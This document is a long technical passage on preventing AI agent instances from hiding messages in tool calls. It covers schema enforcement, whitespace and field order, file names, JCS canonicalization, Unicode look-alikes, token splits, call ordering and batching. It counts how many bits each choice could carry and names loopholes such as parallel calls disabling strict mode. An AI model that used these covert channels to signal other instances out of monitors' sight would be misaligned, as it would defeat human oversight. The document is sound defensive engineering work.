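The three largest providers each offer a mode that enforces a schema during generation. OpenAI's covers both tool calls and ordinary responses. Anthropic has a separate setting for tool calls, and guarantees in *Strict tool use* that the arguments follow the schema and the tool's name is valid. Google's *Structured outputs* covers structured responses, which an agent can use to describe an action, but not the arguments of Gemini's function calls. A designer who relies on Gemini's function calls has to check their arguments separately.

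| Choice | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra fields | Forbidden; the schema must be closed | Forbidden; the schema must be closed | Forbidden only if the designer closes the object |
| Optional fields | Not allowed, but `null` can stand in | Allowed, up to 24 per request | Allowed |
| Field order | As in the schema | Required fields first, then optional ones, each group in schema order | As in the schema |
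| Whitespace | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Strings | Pattern, predefined format or enum | Simple pattern, predefined format or enum; no length limits | Predefined format or enum; no pattern or length limit listed |
| Numbers | Minimum, maximum and step size | No numeric limits | Minimum and maximum |

All three providers now fix the field order, which reduces the example's 720 possible orders to one. Google's guarantee applies to Gemini 2.5 and later models, according to *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025). Castillo's *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs* tested 100 random schemas and found that, before the guarantee, Gemini always put the fields in alphabetical order, which leaves no more choice than any other fixed order. One forum post, *Key Ordering Issue in OpenAI Structured Outputs*, reports fields out of order in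 OpenAI's strict mode. The post is weak evidence of a fault because the poster configured the server address separately, so the request may not have gone to OpenAI directly. A designer can test the order with a few hundred calls.

**Whitespace.** None of the three providers specifies it, so a cautious designer should assume that the model can choose it. In its 2024 description of the sampling process, OpenAI listed an opening brace followed by a line break among the valid first tokens, so at that time the model did have a choice. Even if each place could hold only one space or none, six required fields would have 24 such places, worth 24 bits. The remedy at the schema level is to avoid JSON. OpenAI also offers custom tools, which take a plain string and let the designer supply the grammar, and it recommends stating explicitly where whitespace may occur. For `save_report`, with a single stored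 text to choose from and no file name, this pattern would do:

```
^c104 (md|txt) (low|normal|high) (true|false) (en|de|fr|es)$
```

It matches only the 48 combinations of values counted earlier. The designer gives up the convenience of named fields and has to write a small parser. The other remedy is to keep JSON and have the gateway rewrite each call into a standard form.

**Strings and numbers.** If a string field is unavoidable, a pattern such as `^[a-z0-9]{8}$` limits its length and the characters it can contain. With Google's mode, the gateway has to check these limits itself. Anthropic's mode has no minimum or maximum for numbers, but an enum of whole numbers can limit the range instead. Anthropic uses one for a booking tool that accepts 1 to 10 passengers.

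Anthropic does not guarantee the capitalization of enum values, so the model may return `Conversation Topic 3` when the schema has a lower-case `topic`. This typically affects the first letter of a word after a space. Anthropic advises ignoring case when comparing values, which keeps the tool working but leaves the variation visible in the original text. Single-word values make these changes less likely, and a gateway can replace each returned value with the schema's spelling.

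**Escapes from the schema.** Even in strict mode, output may not follow the schema if the model refuses a request or reaches its token limit in the middle of a call. With Anthropic, the refusal message takes precedence over the schema, and OpenAI returns it in a separate field. In both cases the message is free text, which has more room for hidden signals than all the arguments together. A gateway should replace both refusal text and half-finished calls with a fixed code.

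Strict mode can also be off even if nobody turned it off. If a developer does not set `strict`, one of OpenAI's two main interfaces converts the schema to strict mode if it can, and otherwise uses the schema as guidance without enforcing it. The other interface is non-strict by default. OpenAI rejects an unsuitable schema only if the developer has explicitly set `strict` to `true`. And if a fine-tuned model (one that a customer has trained further) makes several calls in one turn, OpenAI disables strict mode for those calls. An agent running on such a model could therefore remove the restriction by making several calls at once, so the designer should turn parallel calls off.

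Anthropic allows at most 20 strict tools per request and suggests reserving strict mode for tools where a violation causes real problems. That advice is about reliability, and a designer worried about hidden signals should use the 20 for tools whose calls other instances can see. Anthropic's tools for operating a computer or a browser don't support strict mode, so an agent that uses them needs other limits.

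Strict mode also doesn't control whether the agent makes the call, as mistral.rs' *Strict tool calling* notes for its own version of the feature. Any text the agent writes between calls is unconstrained too, unless the designer restricts it separately.

### Whitespace in open-source libraries

Operators who run their own models have more control than a provider's customers because they can choose the grammar library and its settings. The default settings vary by library.

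XGrammar's `xgr.GrammarCompiler` fixes the field order and forbids extra fields by default, but allows any amount of whitespace. The option `max_whitespace_cnt` limits each run of whitespace but can't remove it, because the limit must be at least 1. JSON has four whitespace characters, so even one optional character leaves up to five possibilities, or 2.32 bits, in each place. Setting `any_whitespace` to `False` fixes the spacing. The option `any_order` is best left off, because it lets the field order vary and also stops the library from checking whether required fields are present and whether a field appears twice.

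vLLM, a program for serving open models, has a switch called `disable_any_whitespace` that changes this setting in XGrammar. Another engine, LLGuidance, shows how much the surrounding software matters. In llama.cpp, a program for running models locally, it allows any whitespace and also permits extra fields unless the schema forbids them. The developers of Guidance, for which LLGuidance was originally written, turned flexible whitespace off by default. The llguidance source code supports both behaviors, along with a whitespace pattern that the developer supplies. A designer who knows only which engine a system uses therefore doesn't know whether the spacing is fixed.

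| Software | Whitespace by default | Setting that fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| XGrammar | Any amount | `any_whitespace=False` |
| llama.cpp with LLGuidance | Any amount | A custom grammar |
| Guidance | Fixed | None needed |

A third library, Outlines, also left line breaks and spaces to the model in 2024, according to the discussion *JSON generation fails for Llama-2-7b-chat-hf*. A user there removed this freedom by setting an empty `whitespace_pattern`.

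Fixed spacing can hurt output quality if it differs from the spacing the model learned to write. XGrammar's *xgr.Grammar* warns that forced indentation can do this. A compact one-line style avoids indentation and uses fewer tokens, but a designer should still test it on the model they are using.

### File names, branch names and identifiers

The file name accounts for 41.36 of the 80.45 bits, and any agent that can list the folder can read it. Branch names in a code repository, ticket titles and record identifiers raise the same problem, and their length limits are often higher. There are three ways to produce such a name.

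**The agent chooses the file name.** The only good argument for allowing this is that agents tend to pick names people can understand, which makes files easy to find. Besides carrying hidden information, a chosen name can serve as a meeting place for agents, as page titles did in the wiki experiment by Tan and colleagues.

**The runtime assigns the name.** The runtime is the software that runs the agent and its tools. In Costa and colleagues' system, it stores each tool result under a new variable name, which the model uses to refer to the result in later calls. Constrained sampling can ensure that the model uses only names that exist. A generated name carries 0 bits from the model, provided nothing the model writes affects it. The name may still reveal something about the agent's conduct, since consecutive numbers show how many files it has saved. Generated names are harder to read, but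 the runtime can limit this problem by building them from facts it already has. For example, it could name a branch `task-1042` after the ticket the agent is working on.

**The runtime derives the file name from the content.** A hash function turns data of any length into a short string that looks random, and always gives the same string for the same data. Naming files by their hash prevents duplicates and lets anyone check that a file is unaltered. The agent doesn't write the name, but it can still influence it by choosing the content. If the agent has k versions of a report that would all satisfy the task, it can select among up to k names. A receiver that can see the name but not the file gets up to log₂ k bits. That is 2 bits for four versions and nearly 10 bits for a thousand, and it is easy to find a thousand acceptable wordings of a page of prose.

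Adding a secret key to the hash stops the agent from calculating a name in advance, but the agent can still save several drafts, look at their names and keep the one whose name it wants. Shortening the hash to two hexadecimal digits would cap the channel at 8 bits, but would also give different reports the same name. It is better for the runtime to assign names that other agents can see. A system that needs hashes to detect changes can store them where those agents can't read them.

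### Types as a limit on what gets through

Costa and colleagues aim to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. They use information-flow control, which tracks where data comes from and restricts where it may go. Their system, FIDES, labels each piece of data by how secret and how trustworthy it is, and hides untrusted tool results behind variable names. If the agent needs information from the hidden text, it can query a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools, and constrained sampling forces its answer into a fixed schema. The label on the answer also records its data type, so a policy can place fewer restrictions on a yes-or-no answer than on a string.

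A field's type limits how much information the quarantined model can pass on. A true-or-false answer can carry 1 bit, an enum of n values can carry log₂ n bits, and an unrestricted string has no fixed limit. An attacker can falsify a single bit but can't fit an instruction into it. The same limit applies if the model sends a signal deliberately, because the number of possible answers is the same. Twenty yes-or-no answers can carry 20 bits, so the designer also has to limit the number of questions.

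Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks and prompt-injection attacks. With suitable policies, it stopped every attack. With policies enforced, it completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with the reasoning model o1. With the policies switched off, hiding and revealing data lowered the completion rate by 6.3% relative to the basic agent, and attacks succeeded again, so the types did not provide security on their own. The experiments show that agents can do useful work through narrow types. They assumed a trustworthy model, so they don't show that narrow types would stop two cooperating instances from communicating.

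How narrow the types can be depends on the task. Simon Willison's earlier Dual LLM pattern lets the quarantined model return only opaque variables. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) finds that this restricts the range of tasks too much and proposes types as a way to extend it.

### What constrained output costs in quality

Developers would abandon a schema that made agents much worse at their work. The evidence on whether schemas have this effect conflicts, partly because specifying a format in the prompt and enforcing it in the sampler usually happen together.

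Lee and colleagues tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic, separating the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Asking lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing the format with a grammar lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed that effect with the prompt alone. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) likewise attributes the loss to the prompt, and finds that a well-designed constraint can improve results.

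*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite for three open-weight models. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by only a few points in either direction, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points in Qwen3-8B, 4.4 in gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 in Llama-3.1-8B. The last figure came from a single change, with the task and the schema held constant. Because the effect varies so much between models, an average is of little use to a designer, and the only reliable approach is to measure the model that will be used.

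Small models are at particular risk. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that in models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, the schema may use up a substantial part of the model's capacity, which may lead to a wrong answer in a valid format. A validator won't catch that error. Three recent closed models that Lee and colleagues tested, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, performed almost as well or better when they had to write JSON. But GPT-5.4 nano did badly when a grammar enforced other formats, losing 59 points in mathematics with XML, so a custom grammar like the one above needs its own test.

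Enforcement can also take time. For small models on school mathematics, *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) measured delays 3.6 to 8.2 times as long with constraints as without them. But LLGuidance computes a mask in about 50 microseconds on average, according to llama.cpp, so the delay probably depends a good deal on the software.

Letting the model reason first and write the structured output afterwards helps accuracy most. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, this recovered most of the lost accuracy. The method suits tool calls well, because they are short and the model can think before it writes one. The reasoning must stay out of the call, though, because a field for it would be unlimited free text that travels with the arguments to the tool and the log. Developers sometimes add such a field, and OpenAI's 2024 announcement recommended one called `reasoning_steps` to improve answers.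 Reasoning in a separate part of the output has the same benefit, and the operator can keep it from other agents.

### The finished schema

With these choices made, `save_report` has five fields. The runtime assigns the file name and fills in the list of valid content identifiers, here just one:

```json
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "content_id": {"type": "string", "enum": ["c104"]},
   "format": {"type": "string", "enum": ["md", "txt"]},
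   "priority": {"type": "string", "enum": ["low", "normal", "high"]},
   "notify": {"type": "boolean"},
   "language": {"type": "string", "enum": ["en", "de", "fr", "es"]}},
 "required": ["content_id", "format", "priority", "notify", "language"],
 "additionalProperties": false}
```

The next table shows what each step contributes when the receiver sees the original text of the call. It starts from the same assumptions as the earlier count.

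| Restriction, added to those above it | Bits left per call |
|---|---|
| None | 80.45 |
| Fields in schema order | 71.04 |
| Fixed whitespace | 48.27 |
| All fields required, without `null` | 46.94 |
| File name assigned by the runtime | 5.58 |

Making the optional fields required but nullable would have kept the fourth row at 48.27. The difference is only 1.33 bits because the table leaves the values open. For a task that calls for all three defaults, it is the full 3 bits. The third row's figure holds only if the grammar fixes the spacing or a gateway removes it before another instance sees the call. A provider's strict mode alone does not guarantee this.

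The remaining 5.58 bits come from the choices of format, priority, notification and language. These choices change what the tool does, so stricter spelling rules cannot remove them. If the user has asked for a Markdown file in English with no notification, only the priority is still open, and the call can carry at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

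## Rewriting every call into one standard form

A strict schema can still let a model write the same call in more than one way. In the finished version of `save_report`, optional single spaces alone can carry 20 bits unless the grammar fixes the spacing. Many tools belong to other organizations, and a designer who can't tighten their schemas has to handle every spelling they allow. A normalizer in the gateway helps in both cases because it works on the finished call, regardless of which model wrote it.

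### What a normalizer has to guarantee

Two calls have the same meaning if the tool would do the same thing with either of them. Let N(x) be the text that the normalizer writes when the agent's call is x. N should satisfy three conditions:

1. Calls with the same meaning get the same output.
2. Calls with different meanings get different outputs.
3. A second pass changes nothing, so N(N(x)) = N(x).

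If the normalizer N gives the same output for every spelling of a call x, a receiver that sees only N(x) learns nothing from how the agent wrote the call. N also keeps calls with different meanings distinct so that they remain useful to the user. Replacing every call with an empty one would close the channel too, but the agent could no longer do tasks such as saving a report. Because N is idempotent, meaning N(N(x)) = N(x), a gateway can test whether a call is canonical by checking that normalizing it changes nothing.

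The conditions also ensure that the output means the same as the input, although none of them states this directly. Idempotence means that x and N(x) have the same output. Calls with different meanings never share an output, so x and N(x) must mean the same thing. A normalizer that swapped `md` and `txt` would still give different outputs to calls with different meanings, but it would not be idempotent, because a second pass would swap them back.

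A normalizer therefore can't reduce the 5.58 bits left in the finished `save_report`, because its 48 possible calls all differ in meaning.

### Why it should write a new call

Editing the agent's text directly, for example by deleting spaces and replacing escapes, saves less work than it may seem to. A search-and-replace rule that deletes spaces also deletes them inside strings, which would ruin the text of a report. To avoid that, the editing software has to track where each string starts and ends, which requires building much of a parser. The software also leaves unchanged any spelling choice that its designer didn't think to list.

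A safer normalizer parses the call into a record with one typed slot per field, discards the original text, and writes a new call from the record, so only the values carry over. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) applies the same design to a different problem, making sure that the call a gateway approves is the call the tool runs. Its gateway parses each call once, keeps only the fields in the approved schema, fills in the defaults, and passes on the result.

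Some model APIs return the arguments as a JSON document packed into a string. The normalizer has to parse that document too, because copying it as an ordinary string would preserve every spelling choice. Some tools also take JSON text as a normal argument. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz found 24 such tools on six servers. In every case, only the tool's description mentioned the JSON, not its schema, so the designer has to read the descriptions and mark these arguments by hand.

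### The JSON Canonicalization Scheme

A designer doesn't have to invent the rules for writing the new call. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, published as RFC 8785, define a single way to write any piece of JSON data. They designed JCS for digital signatures and hashes, where one extra space would change the result. Software that follows it does the following:

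1. **Check the data.** No object may repeat a field name. Strings must be valid Unicode, and numbers must fit the double-precision format, which stores each number in 64 bits.
2. **Leave out whitespace** between the parts of the text.
3. **Write strings in one way.** Quotation marks, backslashes and control characters get a fixed escape, and all other characters appear as themselves. `\u0042` therefore becomes `B`.
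4. **Write numbers as JavaScript does.** `4.50` becomes `4.5`, `2e-3` becomes `0.002`, `1E30` becomes `1e+30`, and minus zero becomes `0`.
5. **Sort the fields** of every object by name, including objects nested inside other objects or lists.
6. **Encode the result as UTF-8**, the usual way of storing Unicode text as bytes.

The software must stop with an error when data has no valid form. This applies to the values "not a number" and infinity, and to half of a character that takes two code units.

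JCS sorts field names by their UTF-16 code units, the 16-bit numbers that JavaScript and Java use to store text. The result sometimes differs from the order of the characters' Unicode numbers. In the test data from Rundgren and colleagues, a grinning-face emoji comes before a Hebrew letter with a lower Unicode number, because UTF-16 splits the emoji into two units and the first is lower than the letter's. Sorting by UTF-8 bytes would put the letter first. Either order removes the agent's choice, but all gateways in a system have to use the same one, or one call will have two canonical forms. The two orders are identical if field names contain only plain English letters, digits and underscores.

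### Reducing the example to one form

The original six-field version of `save_report` shows what each rule contributes. As before, the task determines the file name, content and format, and the three optional fields should stay at their defaults.

| Step | Who supplies the rule | Forms left | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call as the agent wrote it | | 12,461,826,048 | 33.54 |
| Remove whitespace | JCS | 1,158 | 10.18 |
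| Sort the fields | JCS | 8 | 3.00 |
| Fill in the defaults | The tool's schema | 1 | 0 |

The starting figure excludes escapes, but including them would not change the result, because JCS gives each string only one spelling. After the last step, the arguments always look like this:

```json
{"content_id":"c104","file_name":"maysales","format":"md","language":"en","notify":false,"priority":"normal"}
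```

JCS can't perform the last step because JSON has no concept of a default value, so the gateway has to add the defaults from the schema before the JCS software writes the call. Removing every field that equals its default would also leave a single form, but filling in the defaults means the tool no longer has to supply them. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz collected 4,693 distinct schemas from 106 servers and found 541 for which the tool received different arguments depending on whether some component had filled in the defaults.

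Models vary in whether they include optional fields, even without any intent to signal. In the same study, five of six commercial models omitted one optional field in all 40 of their calls. GPT-5.4-mini omitted another optional field in 31 of 40 calls and included it in the other nine. If both forms occur in ordinary traffic, a monitor has no reason to flag either.

The designer should check that each default in the schema matches the one the tool uses. If the schema's default priority is `normal` but the tool treats a missing priority as `low`, filling in the default changes the meaning of the call.

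### Lists and strings

JCS sorts the fields of an object but must not change the order of a list. That rule is right for general use because order often matters, as in a list of steps. When order doesn't matter, as in a list of recipients, the designer has to mark the list as unordered so that the gateway can sort it and remove duplicates.

JCS also leaves the contents of strings unchanged, even if a string holds a number or a date. It treats `2019-01-28T07:45:10Z` and `2019-01-28T07:45:10.000Z` as different strings, although they represent the same time. Rundgren and colleagues discuss this pair because some parsers convert the string to a date and write it back in the other style, which makes a signature fail. That conversion is useful in a gateway if it always produces the same style, so the gateway should parse and rewrite such strings, or the schema should allow only one style.

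### Where numbers lose their meaning

Double precision can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³, or 9,007,199,254,740,992, but not every one above it. The next whole number, ending in 993, has no exact representation, so the software stores 9,007,199,254,740,992 instead. If a tool deletes records by number, the normalizer turns calls to delete those two records into the same call. This removes a possible hidden signal, but the tool may then delete the wrong record.

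Larger numbers lose more digits. JCS writes 2⁶⁸ as 295147905179352830000, although the exact value ends in 825856. Fractions can also change: 1424953923781206.25 becomes 1424953923781206.2.

Rundgren and colleagues require applications to put numbers that don't fit into strings. This preserves the digits but reopens a choice of spelling, because `"55"` and `"055"` are different strings. A field that allows up to 19 digits has 18 ways to write 55, with anywhere from 0 to 17 leading zeros, and can carry 4.17 bits. A pattern that forbids leading zeros fixes this:

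```
^(0|[1-9][0-9]{0,18})$
```

For fields that remain numbers, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz recommend that the gateway read each number, write it again and reject it if the value has changed. `4.50` passes because the gateway writes it as `4.5`, which has the same value, while the record number ending in 993 fails.

### Only the canonical bytes may travel

JCS was designed for a different purpose. Using it the way signature systems do would leave the covert channel open, because those systems let the sender transmit the data in its original form. The sender and receiver each compute the canonical version privately, only to make or check the signature. Rundgren and colleagues consider this the main advantage of the approach, because the data stays readable and keeps its natural order.

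A valid signature of this kind does not show how the original call was written. For the six fields above, the same signature is valid for all 12,079,595,520 ways of ordering and spacing them. To prevent hidden signals, the canonical text has to replace the original wherever another AI instance could see the call. JCS allows this because its output is valid JSON, but does not require it.

Forwarding the original call also creates an ordinary security risk. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested a gateway that parsed and checked each call but passed on the original bytes. It failed in all four attack scenarios because the tool parsed those bytes again and could interpret them differently. For tools that run in a separate process, they recommend sending the canonical call with a cryptographic seal so that nobody can alter it on the way.

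The canonical call should go to the log and the conversation history as well as the tool. An operator who needs the original calls for debugging can keep them in a store that no AI instance can read.

The canonical form is less pleasant for people to read. JCS puts everything on one line and orders the parts of a postal address as address, city, name, state and zip code. A log viewer can add line breaks and restore a familiar order on the screen without changing the stored text. This gives the agent no extra choices as long as the viewer applies the same layout to every call.

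### Unicode variants and look-alikes

Unicode can represent some characters in more than one way. The letter é can be a single character, or a plain e followed by a combining accent. The word "résumé" therefore has four spellings that look the same on screen, and the choice among them can carry 2 bits. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS) preserves the difference because Rundgren and colleagues require every component to leave Unicode strings as they are.

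The Unicode standard defines normalization forms that remove such variants. NFC uses the single character wherever one exists, and suits most text. A stronger form, NFKC, also replaces variants such as full-width letters and superscripts, which can change the meaning by turning 10² into 102. A gateway that normalizes strings should do so before it sorts the fields, because normalizing a field name can change its place in the order or make it equal to another name.

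Neither form merges look-alikes from different alphabets, because they are different letters. The Latin and Cyrillic versions of a and e are nearly indistinguishable in most fonts. The name `maysales` has two a's and one e, so choosing the Latin or Cyrillic version of each gives 2³ = 8 names that look the same, or 3 bits. The Unicode Consortium publishes a table of confusable characters, but it is meant for comparing strings, not rewriting them. Using it to convert every Cyrillic а to a Latin a would corrupt Russian text.

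Invisible characters pose a similar problem. A zero-width character takes up no space on the screen, and a gateway can delete it from English text. But in Persian, one such character affects how neighboring letters join, so deleting it changes the text.

The simplest remedy is to keep these characters out of short fields. The pattern `^[a-z0-9]{8}$` excludes them all, and so does a fixed list of values. For longer text, the gateway can allow only the alphabets that the task needs. Metere uses ten stages to reduce how much hidden information outgoing text can carry, and their targets include zero-width characters and look-alikes. It enforces the lossless stages from the first day of deployment. Steps that can damage legitimate text need testing first.

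### Binary formats with one encoding

Some binary formats have rules that give each value a single encoding. These rules are needed because a binary format can encode the same value in more than one way, even without whitespace or escapes.

DER (Distinguished Encoding Rules), the format of the certificates that identify websites, is a restricted version of an older format, BER. In BER, any nonzero byte can stand for "true", so one yes-or-no field has 255 ways to say it and can carry almost 8 bits, while DER allows only one. DER also goes further than JCS, because designers can declare default values and distinguish ordered lists from sets in its schema language. DER omits every field that equals its default and sorts the members of a set, so designers don't need to add rules for either.

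CBOR (Concise Binary Object Representation) is closer to JSON. It can write a small whole number such as 5 in one, two, three, five or nine bytes, and that choice can carry 2.32 bits. Its deterministic encoding rules require the shortest version and a fixed order of fields. They don't cover defaults or the order of lists, so the gateway still has to handle those. CBOR stores whole numbers exactly up to 2⁶⁴ − 1, which avoids most of the problems with double precision.

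Both formats still need the gateway. Models usually write their calls as text, so some software has to convert them, and an ordinary CBOR decoder may accept the longer encodings too. Binary records are also hard for people to inspect. JSON with JCS and a strict schema is more practical for most tool calls, and a binary format makes sense where the tool already uses one.

### Token sequences

Canonical text can still have more than one form if the receiver sees tokens, because many token sequences decode to the same text. The number of such sequences grows exponentially with the text's length (*Broken Tokens?*, 2025). The canonical arguments above are 109 characters long, with 108 places where one token could end and the next begin. That sets an upper limit of 108 bits on what the choice of tokens can carry, over three times the capacity of the original spelling choices. The true figure is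 lower because not every string of characters is a token.

A model that receives tokens directly can react to differences in how the same text is split into tokens. *The Tokens Remember* (2026) points out that two splits of the same text lead to different computations inside the model. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) found that the standard split is in practice the most likely one, but the others also contain useful information.

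If a log stores token numbers, or one model passes its tokens straight to another, the gateway should convert the tokens to text, normalize the text, and encode it again. According to *Broken Tokens?*, a tokenizer based on byte-pair encoding, the most common method, always produces the same token sequence for the same text, so re-encoding removes the sender's choice of how to split the text into tokens.

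The gateway has to encode the whole call at once. If it re-encodes the pieces of a live stream separately, the boundaries between the pieces can remain in the output, and the sender may have influenced where those boundaries are.

### What network engineers learned

People who control a communication path have long rewritten messages without knowing whether the messages contained a hidden signal. Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* describes a wartime censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient wrote back to ask which was meant.

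Network engineers automated the method. *Network Intrusion Detection*, a 2001 paper by Handley, Paxson and Kreibich, proposed a device called a traffic normalizer to help systems that watch a network for attacks. An attacker could evade such a system with ambiguous packets, which the monitor interpreted one way and the target computer another. The normalizer sat in the path of the traffic and rewrote packets so that only one interpretation remained. To find the ambiguities, the team went through the packet headers field by field, much as a designer lists the choices in a call, and found more than 70 normalizations. Their software could process 100,000 packets per second in a test that copied traffic from memory to memory.

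Handley and colleagues also found that some rules damage legitimate traffic. Each packet carries a counter that limits how many routers can forward it. If the counter is low, a monitor can't tell whether the packet will reach its target. Raising the counter removes this uncertainty, but it breaks `traceroute`, a diagnostic program that sends packets with low counters on purpose. The rule rewrites packets with different meanings into the same form, and they let each site decide whether the gain was worth it.

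In *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003) used the idea to block hidden messages. Others had discussed active wardens for almost two decades, but nobody had published a working one for network traffic. The team wrote software that hid data in network protocols, and a warden that stopped it. The warden worked like a firewall and altered all traffic, on the assumption that any packet could contain a hidden message. For example, it set unused padding bits to zero. Los Alamos National Laboratory's reason for not waiting for a detector was that much of the damage may be done by the time anyone reacts to an alarm.

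Fisk and colleagues introduced minimal requisite fidelity to decide how much a warden may change. It is the degree of accuracy that legitimate users still accept but that destroys the hidden message. For a picture, it depends on what people can see, so a warden can add faint noise. Noise would break a network protocol, but a protocol has a specification that defines which bits matter, and the warden can change all the others. The team concluded that a warden can eliminate certain channels in data with rules this well defined.

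The concept applies well to tool calls. The gateway can replace all of a call's spelling, because the tool doesn't need it, but must keep the exact value of `format`, which the tool does need. The prose of a report is closer to a picture, because what can change depends on what its readers would notice.

Handley and colleagues were less optimistic. They noted that if the computers at both ends are compromised, which is the case that matters here, a normalizer can do little to prevent covert channels between them. This is compatible with Fisk and colleagues' result, because packet headers follow a specification while the data inside a packet can be anything, including encrypted text. A call with a narrow schema is like a packet that is nearly all header, so a gateway can remove most of its slack. A large free-text field is more like the data inside a packet, and the gateway can do little to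 prevent covert channels there.

Later wardens used more knowledge about the traffic. *Analyzing Network-Aware Active Wardens in IPv6*, by Lewandowski, Lucena and Chapin, examines a header that lists the routers a packet should visit. A sender could fill each 128-bit address in the list with arbitrary data. The warden used information about the network to accept only the addresses of real routers. With 16 routers, this cuts the capacity of each address from 128 bits to 4. The sender can still signal through the order of real addresses, which the warden can't sort because the order determines the route. The wardens increased round-trip time by about 3%.

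*Glavlit*, by Schear, Kintana and colleagues, applied the method to web servers, the case closest to a gateway for tool calls. The system accepts any request that follows the HTTP standard, but it holds the server's responses to a stricter grammar with a fixed set of header fields. It also checks each field whose correct value it can work out. Otherwise, a server could send one hidden bit per request by reporting the same file as either 1,024 or 1,025 bytes. The check leaves only one possible response. By the same reasoning, a gateway should itself fill in any size, checksum or date in a tool call that it can compute.

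### Repairing a call or rejecting it

When a call arrives in the wrong form, the gateway can rewrite it or refuse it. Lewandowski and colleagues preferred to strip the hidden content from a packet and let it through, because dropping the packet would usually break the legitimate communication as well.

The case for repair is stronger with tool calls because models often write non-canonical calls without bad intent. In a test by Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 200 of 1,120 ordinary calls omitted a default. Their gateway filled it in and blocked none of the calls. A gateway that accepted only canonical calls would have rejected at least those 200, or 18%. After each rejection, the model has to try again, and other instances may be able to see that the call was rejected.

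Repair has a drawback too, because it hides the agent's odd output and the operator may never learn of an attempt to signal. Rejection is also the only safe option if the gateway would have to guess what the agent meant. Tailor combines the two methods. Its verifier first converts a message to canonical form, which removes differences such as field order, and then rejects it if it still doesn't fit the schema, for example because it uses an unsupported alias for a tool.

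The dividing line is whether the call has exactly one meaning:

| Problem in the call | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whitespace, escapes, field order | Repair | None of them affects the meaning |
| Missing default | Repair | The schema supplies the value |
| Members of a set in a different order | Repair | The designer has marked the order as irrelevant |
| Repeated field | Reject | The agent may have meant either value |
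| Number that fails a round trip | Reject | The stored number differs from the one in the call |
| Invalid Unicode or infinity | Reject | JCS defines no form for it |
| Field that the schema doesn't list | Reject | The agent may have relied on it |

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz drop fields that a tool doesn't define instead of rejecting the call. This removes hidden content just as well and keeps the agent working. But if an agent adds `"draft": true` when calling a tool that publishes reports and has no such field, dropping the field publishes a report that the agent meant to hold back. Rejecting the call is safer for tools whose effects are hard to undo.

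## Order, number, size and timing of calls

With the finished schema and a normalizer, the text of a `save_report` call can carry at most 5.58 bits. But other instances may see which calls came before and after it, how many there were, how long each one was, when it arrived, and whether it arrived at all. The agent influences all of these, and a canonical form doesn't restrict them because it applies to one call at a time.

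### Order

An agent with five independent calls to make can order them in 5! = 120 ways, so the order can carry log₂ 120 = 6.91 bits, which is more than the arguments of any one `save_report` call can carry. The order of ten independent calls can carry 21.79 bits.

The remedy is batching, in which the gateway collects calls for a fixed time, sorts them by a fixed key and then releases them. The canonical text of each call is a good key because the order then depends only on which calls are in the batch, so a receiver that can read the calls learns nothing more from their order. Sorting by sequence number would usually preserve the agent's order, because software usually assigns the numbers as calls arrive. Metere similarly sorts images by a hash of their content.

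Shuffling the batch also works. *Mirage* (2026) is a defense for servers that run language models, where the timing and order of answers can reveal what another user asked. It releases each batch of requests in a new random order, and an attack on the order failed for all 120 targets. Sorting is easier to audit because a reviewer can sort the log again and compare, whereas they can't tell from a log whether a shuffle was random.

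Sometimes the task requires certain calls to come before others. Suppose the five calls comment on ticket 17, close ticket 17, comment on ticket 18, close ticket 18, and run an unrelated search. If the ticket system rejects comments on closed tickets, each comment must come before the closing of its ticket, which leaves 120 / (2 × 2) = 30 orders, or 4.91 bits. The gateway can represent such constraints as a dependency graph, with an arrow from each call to any call that must wait for it. It then repeatedly takes the calls that aren't waiting for another and releases the one that comes first by the fixed key. This produces a single order that satisfies every constraint.

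The agent must not specify the dependencies between calls, because it could invent one to get the order it wants. The designer should record in each tool's definition what the tool reads and changes, and which operations must come first. Two calls that write different text to the same document are harder to handle. The last write determines the result, so the order is part of what the calls mean, and the gateway has to keep the order the agent chose.

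Batching is harder if the agent makes one call at a time, because the gateway can't sort a call that the agent hasn't written yet. If the agent doesn't need the result, the gateway can acknowledge the call at once and carry it out at the end of the window. This works for `save_report`, although the agent will learn of any error late. Delaying a search would hold up the agent, which needs the results before it can continue. If other instances see the search only in a log, the gateway can run it immediately and sort the log entries afterwards.

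### Splitting one action into several

An agent adding ten records to a database can often do it in one call or several. If the order of the records is fixed, the agent can either continue the current call or start a new one at each of the nine gaps between records. That gives 2⁹ = 512 ways to divide the work, or 9 bits. A receiver that sees only the number of calls can distinguish ten cases, or about 3.32 bits.

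In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) describe a similar leak in CaMeL, a system that protects agents against prompt injection. If a program repeats a harmless request a secret number of times, anyone who reads the access log can learn the number by counting the requests. They propose capping repetitions and merging repeated operations into one bulk request, but don't test either.

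Merging calls is a stronger remedy than capping their number, because a cap of k calls still leaves k + 1 possible counts, including zero. The gateway can merge calls that arrive in the same window, or the tool's definition can require all the records in one call. However, one invalid record may then hold up the rest. Repeated reads need a different rule, because an agent that keeps checking whether a job has finished can signal through the number of checks. The gateway should do the checking and notify the agent once.

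### Delay, rounding and a fixed pace

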